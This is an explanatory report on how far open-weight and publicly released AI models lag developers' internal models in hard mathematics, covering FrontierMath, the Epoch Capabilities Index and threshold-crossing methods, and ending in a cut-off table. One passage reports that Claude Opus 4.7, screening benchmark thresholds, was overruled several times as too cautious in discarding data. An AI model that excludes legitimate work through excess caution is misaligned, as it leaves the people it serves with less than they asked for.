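# How far publicly released and open-weight AI models trail developers' internal models in hard mathematics, and what the gap does to forecasts

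## What separates internal, released and open-weight models, and what counts as hard mathematics?

AI developers run models inside their own companies before anyone outside can use them. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by such a model, which it had given about 4,000 problems. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that the papers fall into 372 families of results. Any mathematician could read the papers, but nobody outside OpenAI could question the model. OpenAI wrote in its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, that it was working towards a release, but gave no date.

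A week earlier, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, a panel hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study, had released a request to AI companies. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), the group urged them to "stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models" and warned of a "two-tier system" in which the companies get ahead of everyone else. OpenAI responds that it has to test its internal models on mathematics to build the tools that scientists will later get.

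Neither side gave a figure for the gap. Its size matters to mathematicians, who have quickly come to rely on the released models. Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that 25% of mathematics preprints acknowledged some use of AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April. Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and much of the evidence on the gap comes from its tests. The size of the gap also matters to anyone forecasting what AI will do in mathematics by a given date, because the right forecast depends on which models count.

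### Who can run which model

An internal model is one that its developer uses or tests but has not released. A publicly released model is one that the public can use, and it is either closed or open-weight. A closed model runs on computers that the developer controls, and people reach it through an app or a paid programming interface (an API), which lets customers' software send questions and receive replies. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and anyone may download and run them.

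A developer can alter, restrict or withdraw a closed model, so a tester may be unable to reproduce a score from a few months earlier. Nobody can recall open weights once thousands of people have copied them. The largest open-weight models need far more memory than a home computer has, so a university with a computing cluster may be able to run models that a student with a laptop cannot. Epoch AI's researchers estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models of any kind within a year or less (see *Open-weight models*).

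Models move from one group to another. In August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a set of results from an internal version of Astra, which it described as its next major model. By early September GPT-6 Astra was available to the public, as Axios reported in *AI is changing math* (2026). The two versions may still differ, because a developer can continue training a model or add safeguards between the internal result and the release. The released version may therefore be slightly better or worse than the one that produced the results.

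Several degrees of access lie between "internal" and "released". Developers often let chosen outsiders, called trusted testers, try a model early. Epoch AI, for example, had access to a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra and published its scores on a set of unsolved problems on 1 September in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). A model that only testers can use is still internal to the public, but these tests are valuable because outsiders rarely get to measure an unreleased model. Developers also issue early versions called previews. A preview that any paying customer can use counts as released, but one limited to invited partners does not.

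Some models are available to the public in an app but not through an API. GPT-5 Pro, Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and xAI's Grok 4 Heavy had no API when Epoch AI tested them for *FrontierMath Tier 4*, so its staff had to enter each problem into the web apps and grade the answers by hand. Once GPT-5 Pro had an API, Epoch AI tested it again in its usual scaffold, the tools, prompts and repeated attempts that a tester wraps around a model. It solved six problems both times, though not exactly the same six. An app-only model ordinarily counts as publicly released, but it is slow and awkward to test, and its scores may appear late for that reason alone.

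Anthropic has made restricted release a regular practice. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is available to all users, while organisations must apply for Mythos. The pairing dates from June 2026, when Fable gave ordinary subscribers the abilities of a model that Anthropic had until then withheld (Bonifacic, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*). Because the safeguards concern other subjects, a mathematician probably loses little by using Fable instead of Mythos, so the public release of Mythos's mathematical abilities can be dated to the release of Fable.

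In December 2026 the leading closed models are Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, and GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released the same month in ChatGPT Work, its coding tool Codex and its API (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). A model's overall ranking is an imperfect guide to its mathematical ability. In September Epoch AI scored GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score fitted to a model's results on many benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics-only version of the index, while Fable 5.1 led on software engineering, 167 to 164. Among open-weight models, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai led Epoch AI's cybersecurity index in October. It is therefore a natural candidate for the strongest open-weight model overall, though a lead in cybersecurity is only indirect evidence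 about mathematics.

### What the tests ask for

"Hard mathematics" covers very different tasks, and the differences affect how reliable a measured gap is. Some tests require only a final answer. Others require a written proof that experts grade, and the hardest use problems that no human has solved.

The main final-answer test is FrontierMath, a set of original problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1–3 as ranging from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones that would suit an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 as research-level. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days or, in Tier 4, weeks. Only twelve of the problems in the current version are public. It has 338 in total, 295 in Tiers 1–3 and 43 in Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

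During a test the model can reason at length and run Python code, within a limit of one million tokens (the word fragments in which a language model reads and writes). It must then submit a short Python function that returns the answer, often a whole number or an algebraic expression. A right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero. This makes the test easy to run and grade uniformly on both open-weight and closed models. But the reasoning isn't graded, so a model that reaches the right answer by an unjustified shortcut earns the same point as one that could have proved it.

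The answer key also has to be right, and much of it was wrong for a long time. On 12 June 2026 Epoch AI released a version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing another 12. Scores from before and after that date come from different tests, so comparing a closed model's old score with an open-weight model's new one can create or hide a gap without any change in ability.

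FrontierMath is a private benchmark, a test whose problems stay unpublished so that developers cannot train models on them. OpenAI, however, has seen most of them. It paid for the benchmark and owns the 300 problems it first commissioned. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI has the statements and solutions to all of these except a holdout set of 50, for which it was to get only the statements. Epoch AI may test any company's model on the problems but may not show them to other developers without OpenAI's written permission. Before the June 2026 correction, OpenAI had 28 of Tier 4's 48 unpublished problems, with solutions, and Epoch AI kept the other 20 to itself.

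Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know of these terms, and Epoch AI has said it should have told them. The safeguard against misuse was a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material, according to public remarks by Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, reported by The Decoder. This is weak protection, and a company could in principle use the problems to choose between versions of a model without training on them.

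GPT-5 Pro solved eight Tier 4 problems at least once over its two runs, and five of those were among the 20 held-out problems that OpenAI had never seen. It solved a quarter of the unseen problems and about a tenth of the others, the opposite of what one would expect if OpenAI's access had helped. Eight solved problems are too few to settle the question. If access does help, it helps OpenAI's own closed and internal models and makes every open-weight model look further behind than it is.

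Proof-based tests remove the shortcut problem but require human labour. The best known is the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for secondary-school students. Graders award up to seven points for each of six written solutions, for a maximum of 42. An OpenAI model scored 35 on the 2025 contest, which is gold-medal level. The problems are new each year, so no model can have trained on them when the contest opens, but solutions spread online within days. A model that attempts the 2025 paper a year later may have trained on the answers, which makes it harder to tell when open-weight models caught up.

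First Proof, a project run by a team of mathematicians, applies the same method to problems from current research. Companies took part in its pilot round in February 2026 with internal systems. The organisers changed the rules for the next round: "we need to test publicly available models," Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician on the team, says in Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (2026). The entrants were ChatGPT-5.5 Pro and three systems from university groups. Testing public models makes the results more useful to working mathematicians, but it means the second round covers only the released side of the gap. In the pilot, Scientific American notes, the companies' own efforts had done far better than their public models.

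Unsolved problems have no answer key, so solutions are hard to check. Epoch AI's separate collection, *About FrontierMath*: Open Problems, includes only problems whose solutions a computer can verify directly. The more general method is for a mathematician or a model to write the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) uses this method for 68 of the many conjectures that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied, all of them open in August 2026. A program named Comparator confirms that the model's submission proves exactly the official Lean statement from permitted axioms, then replays the proof through Lean's kernel, the small core that checks the logic.

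A proof that passes is correct unless the checker has a bug. The other risk is that the problem was mistranslated into Lean, in which case the proof settles a different question. Epoch AI took 50 of its 68 statements from an existing Google DeepMind library and used AI to write the other 18. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who catalogues Erdős's problems, then reviewed those 18.

Lean can also make a model look weaker than it is. When an OpenAI model resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, the proof in ordinary mathematical prose was 18 pages long. The later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove from first principles a deep theorem that the paper could cite. A model might find such a proof but run out of budget before formalising it.

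The larger problem with using open problems as a measure is selection, because a company that announces a solved conjecture need not mention the ones its model failed to solve. A benchmark score counts those failures. The advisory group asked companies to disclose how many problems of comparable difficulty they had tried and how they chose them. OpenAI's figure of about 4,000 attempted problems partly provides this, and works out to one family of results for about every eleven problems. No such figure exists for most earlier announcements.

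### Two gaps, and the dates that mark them

Two lags separate people who can use only open-weight models from developers' internal models. The release lag is the time between an internal model reaching a given level and a publicly released model doing so. The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching a given level and an open-weight model doing so. A developer can end the release lag at any time by releasing its model, but the open-weight lag usually lasts until another company builds an equally good model and publishes its weights.

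The release lag and the open-weight lag can move in opposite directions. If a developer holds back its best model for an extra three months, the release lag grows. Meanwhile, open-weight developers gain on the closed models already released, so the open-weight lag shrinks. A reader who follows only the open-weight lag will conclude that access is becoming more equal, even though the best model is as far out of reach as before. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. That estimate counts from the closed model's release, so it leaves out any lead the internal models had.

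Measuring either gap in time requires a fixed score. The usual method is to compare first-crossing dates, the dates on which any model in each group first reaches that score. Suppose a test has 100 problems and the threshold is 60. An internal model scores 62 on 10 January. A released closed model scores 57 in March, which is below the threshold, and another scores 61 on 10 May. The first open-weight model to pass the threshold scores 66 on 10 August. The release lag at 60 points is then four months and the open-weight lag is three, so a person restricted to open-weight models has access to that level seven months after the internal model reached it.

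The two lags add up exactly because both refer to the same test and the same score. At a threshold of 65 the answer would be different, because only the August open-weight model has crossed it. The January date is the least certain of the three, since outsiders know it only if the developer publishes it. If the company's model had already reached 60 in November without an announcement, the true release lag would be six months, and the public record would show only four of them.

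## How is a lag between models turned into months?

Analysts describe the distance between open-weight and closed models in two ways, named for the axes of a chart that plots scores against dates. The vertical gap is the difference between the best closed score and the best open-weight score on a given date. The horizontal gap is the time between when a closed model first reached a given score and when an open-weight model first did. Suppose the best closed model scores 70% on a test today, and the best open-weight model, released today, scores 60%, which a closed model first reached five months ago. The vertical gap is ten percentage points and the horizontal gap is five months.

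The vertical gap becomes misleading as scores on a test approach 100%. A closed leader at 98% has almost no room left to improve, so any gain by open-weight models narrows the gap in points, even if they remain as many months behind as before. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. The horizontal gap is less affected, but it also becomes unreliable near the top, where one or two lucky answers can decide which model reached 97% first.

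### A common scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around the ceiling by combining tests of different difficulty. It borrows from Item Response Theory, a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, puts the capability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks on the same numerical scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

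expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, or ECI, and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope, α, determines how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all three quantities from benchmark scores alone, without information about release dates or developers. It then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has an ECI of 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, has an ECI of 150.

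The formula illustrates the ceiling effect. ARC-AGI, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. An open-weight model with an ECI of 141.4 should score 30% on it, and a closed model at 149.4 should score 70%. If both gain 20 ECI points, their expected scores become 97% and 99%. The gap on the test falls from 40 percentage points to less than three, though the models are still eight ECI points apart.

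ECI has no maximum, but it can only rank new models while some benchmarks remain hard for them. Epoch AI now rates a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores fall between 10% and 90%.

### Epoch AI's daily comparison

In May 2026 Epoch AI used the index to measure the open-weight lag on every day from 1 January to 28 May. For each day, it took the highest-ECI open-weight model available by then and found the most recent date on which the overall record-holder was not significantly better than that model. The lag was the number of days between the two dates. Epoch AI then averaged the daily lags.

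ECI scores are uncertain because they depend on which benchmarks each model happened to take. To measure this uncertainty, the researchers used bootstrap samples, repeatedly drawing a random set of results from the full data, in which some results appeared more than once and others not at all, and refitting the index each time. They compared the open-weight model with each past record-holder within the same sample, so that a sample that raised every model's score would not change their order. If the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of the samples, they considered the record-holder "not significantly better" and treated the open-weight model as having plausibly caught up.

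The average lag was four months, and the average vertical gap was 8 ECI points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. The 5% rule shortens the lag, which would be six months if the open-weight model's central estimate had to be strictly higher than the record-holder's.

The Chinese company Moonshot, for example, released the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 on 20 April. Its ECI in the May data was 151.6. The first model to score higher was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, at 153.5, on 18 November 2025, so under the strict rule K2.6 was five months behind at release. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. K2.6 was still the best open-weight model in the data on 28 May, so the lag had grown to more than six months. Under the 5% rule, K2.6 might count as level with Gemini 3 Pro, which was less than two points ahead, and perhaps with GPT-5.2 Pro, which was 2.6 points ahead. If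 it matched both, the lag would be counted from 5 February 2026, when GPT-5.3 Codex took the record, and would be under four months on 28 May.

The 5% rule favors the open-weight model, especially when data are scarce. If a model has few benchmark results, its sampled ECI scores vary widely, so it beats a stronger rival in more of the samples. The four-month figure therefore measures the lag behind the most recent leading model that the best open-weight model might plausibly equal. The six-month figure is closer to what most people mean by a lag, and to a difference between first-crossing dates.

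### Checking the months against the points

The gap in ECI points can also be converted to months as a separate check. Epoch AI found that the record ECI has risen at a nearly constant 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The record among other models rose by only 6 points a year. At 14 points a year, a gap of 8 points equals about 6.9 months, and the interval of 7 to 11 points equals 6 to 9.4 months.

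This is much longer than four months, mostly because of the 5% rule, which has no counterpart in the conversion. The smaller difference between 6.9 months and six arises because models improve in steps, while the trend is a smooth line. In the September 2026 data behind the trend, Kimi K2.6 scores 151.0, slightly lower than in May because the index shifts as new results arrive. The trend line passed 151 at the end of August 2025, but no model did until Gemini 3 Pro in November. When K2.6 was released, it was therefore about seven and a half months behind the trend line but only five months behind the first model to pass 151.

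The conversion also depends on the pace of progress. At the older rate of 6 points a year, the same 8-point gap would equal a lag of 16 months. If the gap in points stays constant while progress speeds up, open-weight models trail by fewer months.

Epoch AI's earlier study, from October 2025, estimated the lag at 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3, and the vertical gap at 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14. It covered January 2023 to October 2025, when the gap sometimes closed completely. For example, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model until o1-mini came out in September 2024. The study also measured the horizontal distance at each ECI level and averaged over levels, whereas the May estimate averaged over days. A long wait for the next open-weight release therefore weighs more heavily in the May figure.

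Given these differences, and because four months lies well inside the earlier interval, the rise from three months to four is weak evidence that open-weight models fell further behind. Both studies also counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored slightly below the model it was compared with. The October study counted DeepSeek-V2 as having caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, although DeepSeek-V2 scored 125 and GPT-4 scored 126.

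The October researchers warned that the latest gap probably looked too large, because they lacked scores for new open-weight models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They expected these models to beat DeepSeek's R1 of May 2025, then the best open-weight model on the scale. Epoch AI data from the following May show that the gap had looked too large, but not because of gpt-oss-120b, which scored 140.8, below R1's 142.2. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, an open-weight model from July 2025 whose score had been missing in October, scored 145.8, about three and a half points above R1.

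The gap narrowed over the summer of 2026. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes the two months to late August as a breakout period for open models and singles out GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. In Epoch AI's September data, Kimi K3, released on 16 July, scores 157.3, just over 5 points below the leader at the time, Claude Fable 5. The first closed model to reach K3's level was GPT-5.4 Pro, released 4.4 months earlier on 5 March. Converting the point gap into months also gives 4.4 months here. Comparing release dates in the same way, the best open-weight model had been more than six months behind on 28 May, so a lag quoted without a date can easily be wrong by a couple of months.

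### The index matters as much as the method

The choice of index can double the measured lag, even when the method stays the same. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied the strict horizontal method to a different composite score, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. It compared each open-weight model that beat all earlier open-weight models with the first closed model to score at least as high. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, trailed GPT-5.4 by 3.4 months. On the same index, the lag had been as long as 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024.

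ECI puts the same model further behind. GLM-5.2 scores 152.0 in the September data. Gemini 3 Pro was the first closed model to reach that level, almost seven months before GLM-5.2's release. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, compared GLM-5.2's performance on cybersecurity tasks with that of older closed models. The closest match was Claude Opus 4.6 on short tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 on longer ones, which put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind. So the same model could be three to seven months behind at release, depending on the tasks used to test it.

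This is a problem for anyone who wants a figure for mathematics, since ECI and the Artificial Analysis index both include many other subjects. The mathematics-only version of ECI partly helps. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that this version keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index but re-estimates each model's capability from its mathematics results alone, which changes the rankings. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most earlier Claude models scored lower on mathematics than their general ECI would suggest, though Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point of that level. The lag in mathematics may therefore be measured from a different closed model than the general lag.

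The mathematics index cannot show whether mathematics is advancing faster than other subjects, because Epoch AI scales it to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. Converting a mathematics gap into months at 14 points a year would therefore assume that mathematics advances at the same pace as other subjects. Comparing the dates on which models reached the same mathematics score avoids that assumption.

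Narrower tests suggest that the lag in some areas is longer than the general average. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the open-weight lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. On a test of reasoning about photographs of half-assembled furniture, the lag was about seven months.

### Counting threshold crossings

Another method, which doesn't use an index, takes each benchmark separately and compares the dates when models first crossed set score thresholds, usually spaced 5 percentage points apart. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds when it came out on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek's R1 crossed several of the same ones on 20 January 2025, so the lag at each of those thresholds is 4.3 months.

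In May 2026 a group of analysts applied this method to 17 benchmarks and collected about 110 usable crossings. Nine of the benchmarks were public, and eight were private or partly so. The best open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind on the private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones. On both kinds of benchmark, the lag was shortest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and had grown since. Because the two sets share no benchmarks, this common pattern is unlikely to come from a quirk of one or two of them.

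When an open-weight model matches an earlier closed model, the gap between them can be assigned to either model's date, and the choice changes the trend. The backward-looking gap is assigned to the open-weight model's date and measures the age of the closed models that open-weight models could match on that date. The forward-looking gap is assigned to the closed model's date and measures how long open-weight models took to match it. Policymakers usually want the forward-looking gap for today's best closed models, but nobody can know it until open-weight models catch up.

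Using forward-looking gaps, which are dated by when closed models reached each score, would also bias the results for recent months. Suppose closed models pass 30% on a test in January, 40% in April and 50% in July. The best open-weight model scores 25% until October, when a new one scores 52% and closes gaps of nine, six and three months at once. Dated by the closed models, the lag appears to shrink steadily from nine months in January to three in July, even though one release closed all three gaps. If the new model had scored only 35%, the two later gaps would still be open and would be missing from the data. The analysts therefore used the backward-looking date, which places all three gaps in October.

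The same example shows why threshold counts tend to give longer lags than indexes do. When an open-weight release passes several thresholds at once, the average includes old gaps as well as the recent one. The gaps of nine, six and three months average six, but the lag is three months if measured only at the level the new model reached, as yaroslavvb measures it. The analysts found this effect with Kimi K2.5 on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC-AGI, where the model closed a gap of about ten months although it was less far behind the closed leaders than that. The 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks are therefore not directly comparable with Epoch AI's four or six.

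### Why the lag looks longer on private tests

With the same method, the lag on private tests is nearly twice the lag on public ones, so the choice of method can't explain this difference. The most obvious possible explanation is that developers of open-weight models train towards public tests. They may fail to remove benchmark problems from their training data, or keep adjusting a model until its benchmark scores rise. Closed developers can do this too, but the pattern would appear if open-weight developers did it more. Epoch AI considers this plausible and warns that its own index could understate the gap for the same reason, since it relies partly on public tests.

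The comparison is not proof, because the private and public tests differ in more than secrecy. The public group includes GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and MMLU, an old multiple-choice test on which scores are close to the maximum. The private group includes FrontierMath and both versions of ARC-AGI. Open-weight models may be weaker on harder and less familiar problems, whether or not those problems have been published. The scores also come from different sources. About 70% of the GSM8K results are the developers' own figures, and developers choose favourable settings. A better test would give models published and unpublished problems of the same type and difficulty. The next section covers the lag on FrontierMath, which at least tests a single subject.

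Another possible explanation is that private tests understate the abilities of open-weight models. Testers do not want to send secret problems to a developer's own servers, so they often run these models through outside hosting companies that promise to keep no data, and these companies sometimes introduce faults that lower scores. To account for a four-month difference, the faults would have to lower a model's score by about 4.7 ECI points at the current pace. By the ECI formula, that is roughly 24 percentage points in the middle of the scale on ARC-AGI, and 9 on WeirdML, a private test of unusual machine-learning tasks with a much gentler slope. Testers would probably notice a fault that lowered a score by 24 points, so poor hosting might explain part of the difference on some tests but is unlikely to explain most of it.

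Luck also lengthens the measured lag. The first model to cross a threshold has often scored a little above its true ability. Suppose a model's true score is 58% and its results vary from run to run with a standard deviation of about 3 points. It has a 25% chance of scoring 60% or more, but if four such models are tested, the chance that at least one does is 69%. Testers usually run more closed models than open-weight ones, which gives closed models more chances to cross early. Because this also happens on public tests, it would explain the difference between public and private tests only if the imbalance were greater on private ones.

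The measured lag is too long if testers skipped a strong open-weight model, and too short if they skipped an early closed one. The analysts therefore tried to discard any threshold where an untested model would probably have changed the result. Claude Opus 4.7 made the first judgement on each threshold, and the analysts overruled it several times when they thought it too cautious, each time keeping a data point it would have discarded. Discarding doubtful thresholds is sensible, but the 110 crossings still depend on guesses about how untested models would have scored.

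Finally, some closed developers may have had an advantage on the "private" tests. OpenAI has seen most of FrontierMath, and the organisers of ARC-AGI have sent their semi-private problems to closed models through companies' APIs. If this exposure raised closed models' scores, those models crossed thresholds too early, which makes the lag measured on private benchmarks too long. At most four of the eight private benchmarks have this problem. WeirdML, the reasoning test SimpleBench and the task suite of METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI can complete, do not. Recalculating the lag without FrontierMath and ARC-AGI would show how much the exposure matters.

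These objections make the upper end of the private range less certain, but none of them makes the public figure more reliable. Public benchmarks seem to understate how far behind open-weight models are on hard, unfamiliar problems, whether because models are trained towards the tests or because the tests contain easier material. Four months is therefore probably too short an estimate of the lag in mathematics of that kind.

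### What neither method counts

The threshold count, like the index, leaves out the time a closed model spent inside the company before release. Epoch AI lists this as one reason its estimate may be too low, since the leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models. Its May table lists Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician as "Unreleased" and gives no ECI for it.

OpenAI's o3 shows how much the starting date can matter. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, which the table gives as its publication date, and released it on 16 April 2025. The first open-weight model with a higher ECI was Kimi K2.5, on 27 January 2026. Open-weight models therefore took a little over nine months to pass o3 if we count from its release, or more than thirteen if we count from its announcement. OpenAI must have had the model for some time before announcing it.

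## How far behind are open-weight models on unpublished mathematics problems?

Around the turn of 2025–26, Epoch AI ran several Chinese open-weight models on FrontierMath, including versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi. The best of them trailed the closed leaders by about seven months on Tiers 1–3, according to Aigazine's *Chinese AI models trail frontier systems by 7 months on math benchmarks*. The closed models ahead of them included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. That lag put the open-weight models roughly level with the closed models of spring 2025, when OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini. The lag was typical, since Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed US ones on its general index by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14.

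On Tier 4, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved one of the 48 unpublished problems, and the other open-weight models solved none. GPT-5 Pro had solved six in each of its two runs. One solved problem is too little to measure a lag, because it is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from almost zero to about 11%, or about five of the 48 problems.

By July 2026, the open-weight model Kimi K3 had scored about 39% on Tier 4, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models had scored close to 90%, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. The tier had 41 unpublished problems by then, so those scores correspond to 16 problems for Kimi K3 and 36 or 37 for the leading closed models. The best open-weight result had risen from one problem to 16 in under eight months, but it was still about 20 problems short of the best closed results. Some of the rise came from a change in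 the test.

### What the June 2026 correction changed

In May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists the changes made in June after a human review. Epoch AI corrected 123 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 and removed five. In Tier 4, the hardest tier, it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven, or 14%.

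A model can lose a point it deserved because a problem is faulty. Suppose no model could earn credit on any of the 19 faulty Tier 4 problems. A perfect solver would then have scored 62% on the old version and 100% on the new one. A closed model able to solve half of the sound problems would have scored 31% before the correction and 50% after it. Comparing that old 31% with Kimi K3's new 39% would make Kimi K3 look ahead, although it would be 11 points behind on the new version.

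The errors also made gaps between models look smaller. Under the same assumption, two models that score 40% and 90% on the corrected Tier 4 would have scored about 25% and 56% on the old one, so a gap of 50 points would have looked like 31. This is the extreme case, since some of the errors may not have lowered any model's score.

Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports, citing Epoch AI's posts, that the correction raised scores across the board but left the rankings broadly similar. The seven-month lag on Tiers 1–3 is therefore probably still sound, because it depends on the order in which models reached a score, and both groups were tested on the same faulty problems. Exact scores are harder to compare because Epoch AI began by rescoring only a selection of notable models, so an older open-weight model may have only an old score.

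### Contest problems hide the gap

The gap almost disappears on public contest problems. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated the open-weight GLM-5.2 on 143 problems it adapted from three advanced contests for American secondary-school students. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives a score for each contest. Averaged over the three, GLM-5.2 scored 97.3% and DeepSeek V4 Pro, also open-weight, scored 96.4%, compared with 98.4% for GPT-5.5, 97.4% for Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview and 96.7% for Claude Opus 4.8.

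The best of these five models scored two points higher than the worst. The prompt made a larger difference, as scores were 5–10% lower without the answer format that Z.ai recommends and CAISI used. Faulty hosting is unlikely to have distorted the open-weight results, because CAISI ran the models on its own servers and reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two other benchmarks.

Across all subjects, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. It put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading US models. So the contest results don't mean that open-weight models have caught up in mathematics. The contest problems are too easy to separate the models, and they were public before any of the five came out.

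On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The two models were much closer on SWE-bench Verified, an easier public test of software repairs, where they scored 75% and 81%. This fits the longer lags on private benchmarks reported in *How far behind are open models*, and it suggests that the wide gap on FrontierMath is not limited to mathematics.

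### Did Kimi K3 nearly catch up?

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, five weeks after Claude Fable 5 and one week after GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), the release "reset the AI race overnight". Until then, US companies and officials had relied on estimates that China was six to 12 months behind.

Good evidence supported this view. Kimi K3 scored 1,679 to Fable 5's 1,631 in a test by the evaluator Arena, in which people compare web pages built by two models. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 48-point lead means winning about 57% of comparisons. Kimi K3 also came third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Cloutier and colleagues, writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, ranked it above Fable 5 on their own composite of coding tasks and agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps, but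 they still preferred Fable 5 for their daily work.

The first reason to doubt that open-weight models have caught up is the choice of tests. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) examined the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published with Kimi K3. The model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12, but 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work, and none was a serious test of mathematics. The Artificial Analysis index similarly puts 58% of its weight on agentic tasks and short coding problems. scaling01 estimated that Kimi K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the US leaders on that index, but the same method gave 4.4 to 5.3 months on ECI, which covers a wider range of subjects.

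Kimi K3 did much worse on FrontierMath, where scaling01 found it still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old. Mixing old and new scores cannot explain this gap. Old scores run lower, so comparing an old score for GPT-5.2 Pro with a new one for Kimi K3 would have made the gap look smaller.

OpenAI's access to many of the problems can't explain the gap to the leaders either, because Anthropic has no such access and its models also scored close to 90% on Tier 4. The access could still affect the seven-month figure, because that comparison is with an OpenAI model. GPT-5.2 Pro also uses more computation per question than an ordinary model, so part of the lag may reflect how much computing the tester paid for.

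Chance could distort the lag in months more than the gap in points. With 16 correct answers out of 41, Kimi K3's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 55%, which is still far below 90%. But a few lucky or unlucky answers could change which older closed model it matches. If Kimi K3 is slightly better than GPT-5.2 Pro, its closest match would be a closed model from early 2026, and the lag would be closer to five months.

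On this evidence, Kimi K3 had caught up in building web pages and come close in some agentic work, but it was still well behind in hard mathematics. A mathematician who relied on a general ranking to choose a model in July 2026 would have badly overestimated Kimi K3's mathematical ability.

Open-weight models may also take longer to match the closed leaders than these lags suggest. In July scaling01 extended the trend in Chinese models' ECI scores to estimate when they would match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given to selected organisations in April. The trend reaches that level in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview appeared. The trend for Moonshot's models alone reaches it in late December 2026, after about eight and a half months. Both projections assume steady progress, and neither is specific to mathematics.

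### When each group reached the same level

Moonshot at first offered Kimi K3 only through its own service. It published the weights, a 1.56-terabyte download, on 27 July (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). The table uses this date because Kimi K3 was not open-weight until then, which makes each of its lags 11 days longer than if counted from the announcement.

| Level | First closed model | First open-weight model | Lag |
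|---|---|---|---|
| ECI of 148.2 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | Kimi K2.5, 27 January 2026 | 5.7 months |
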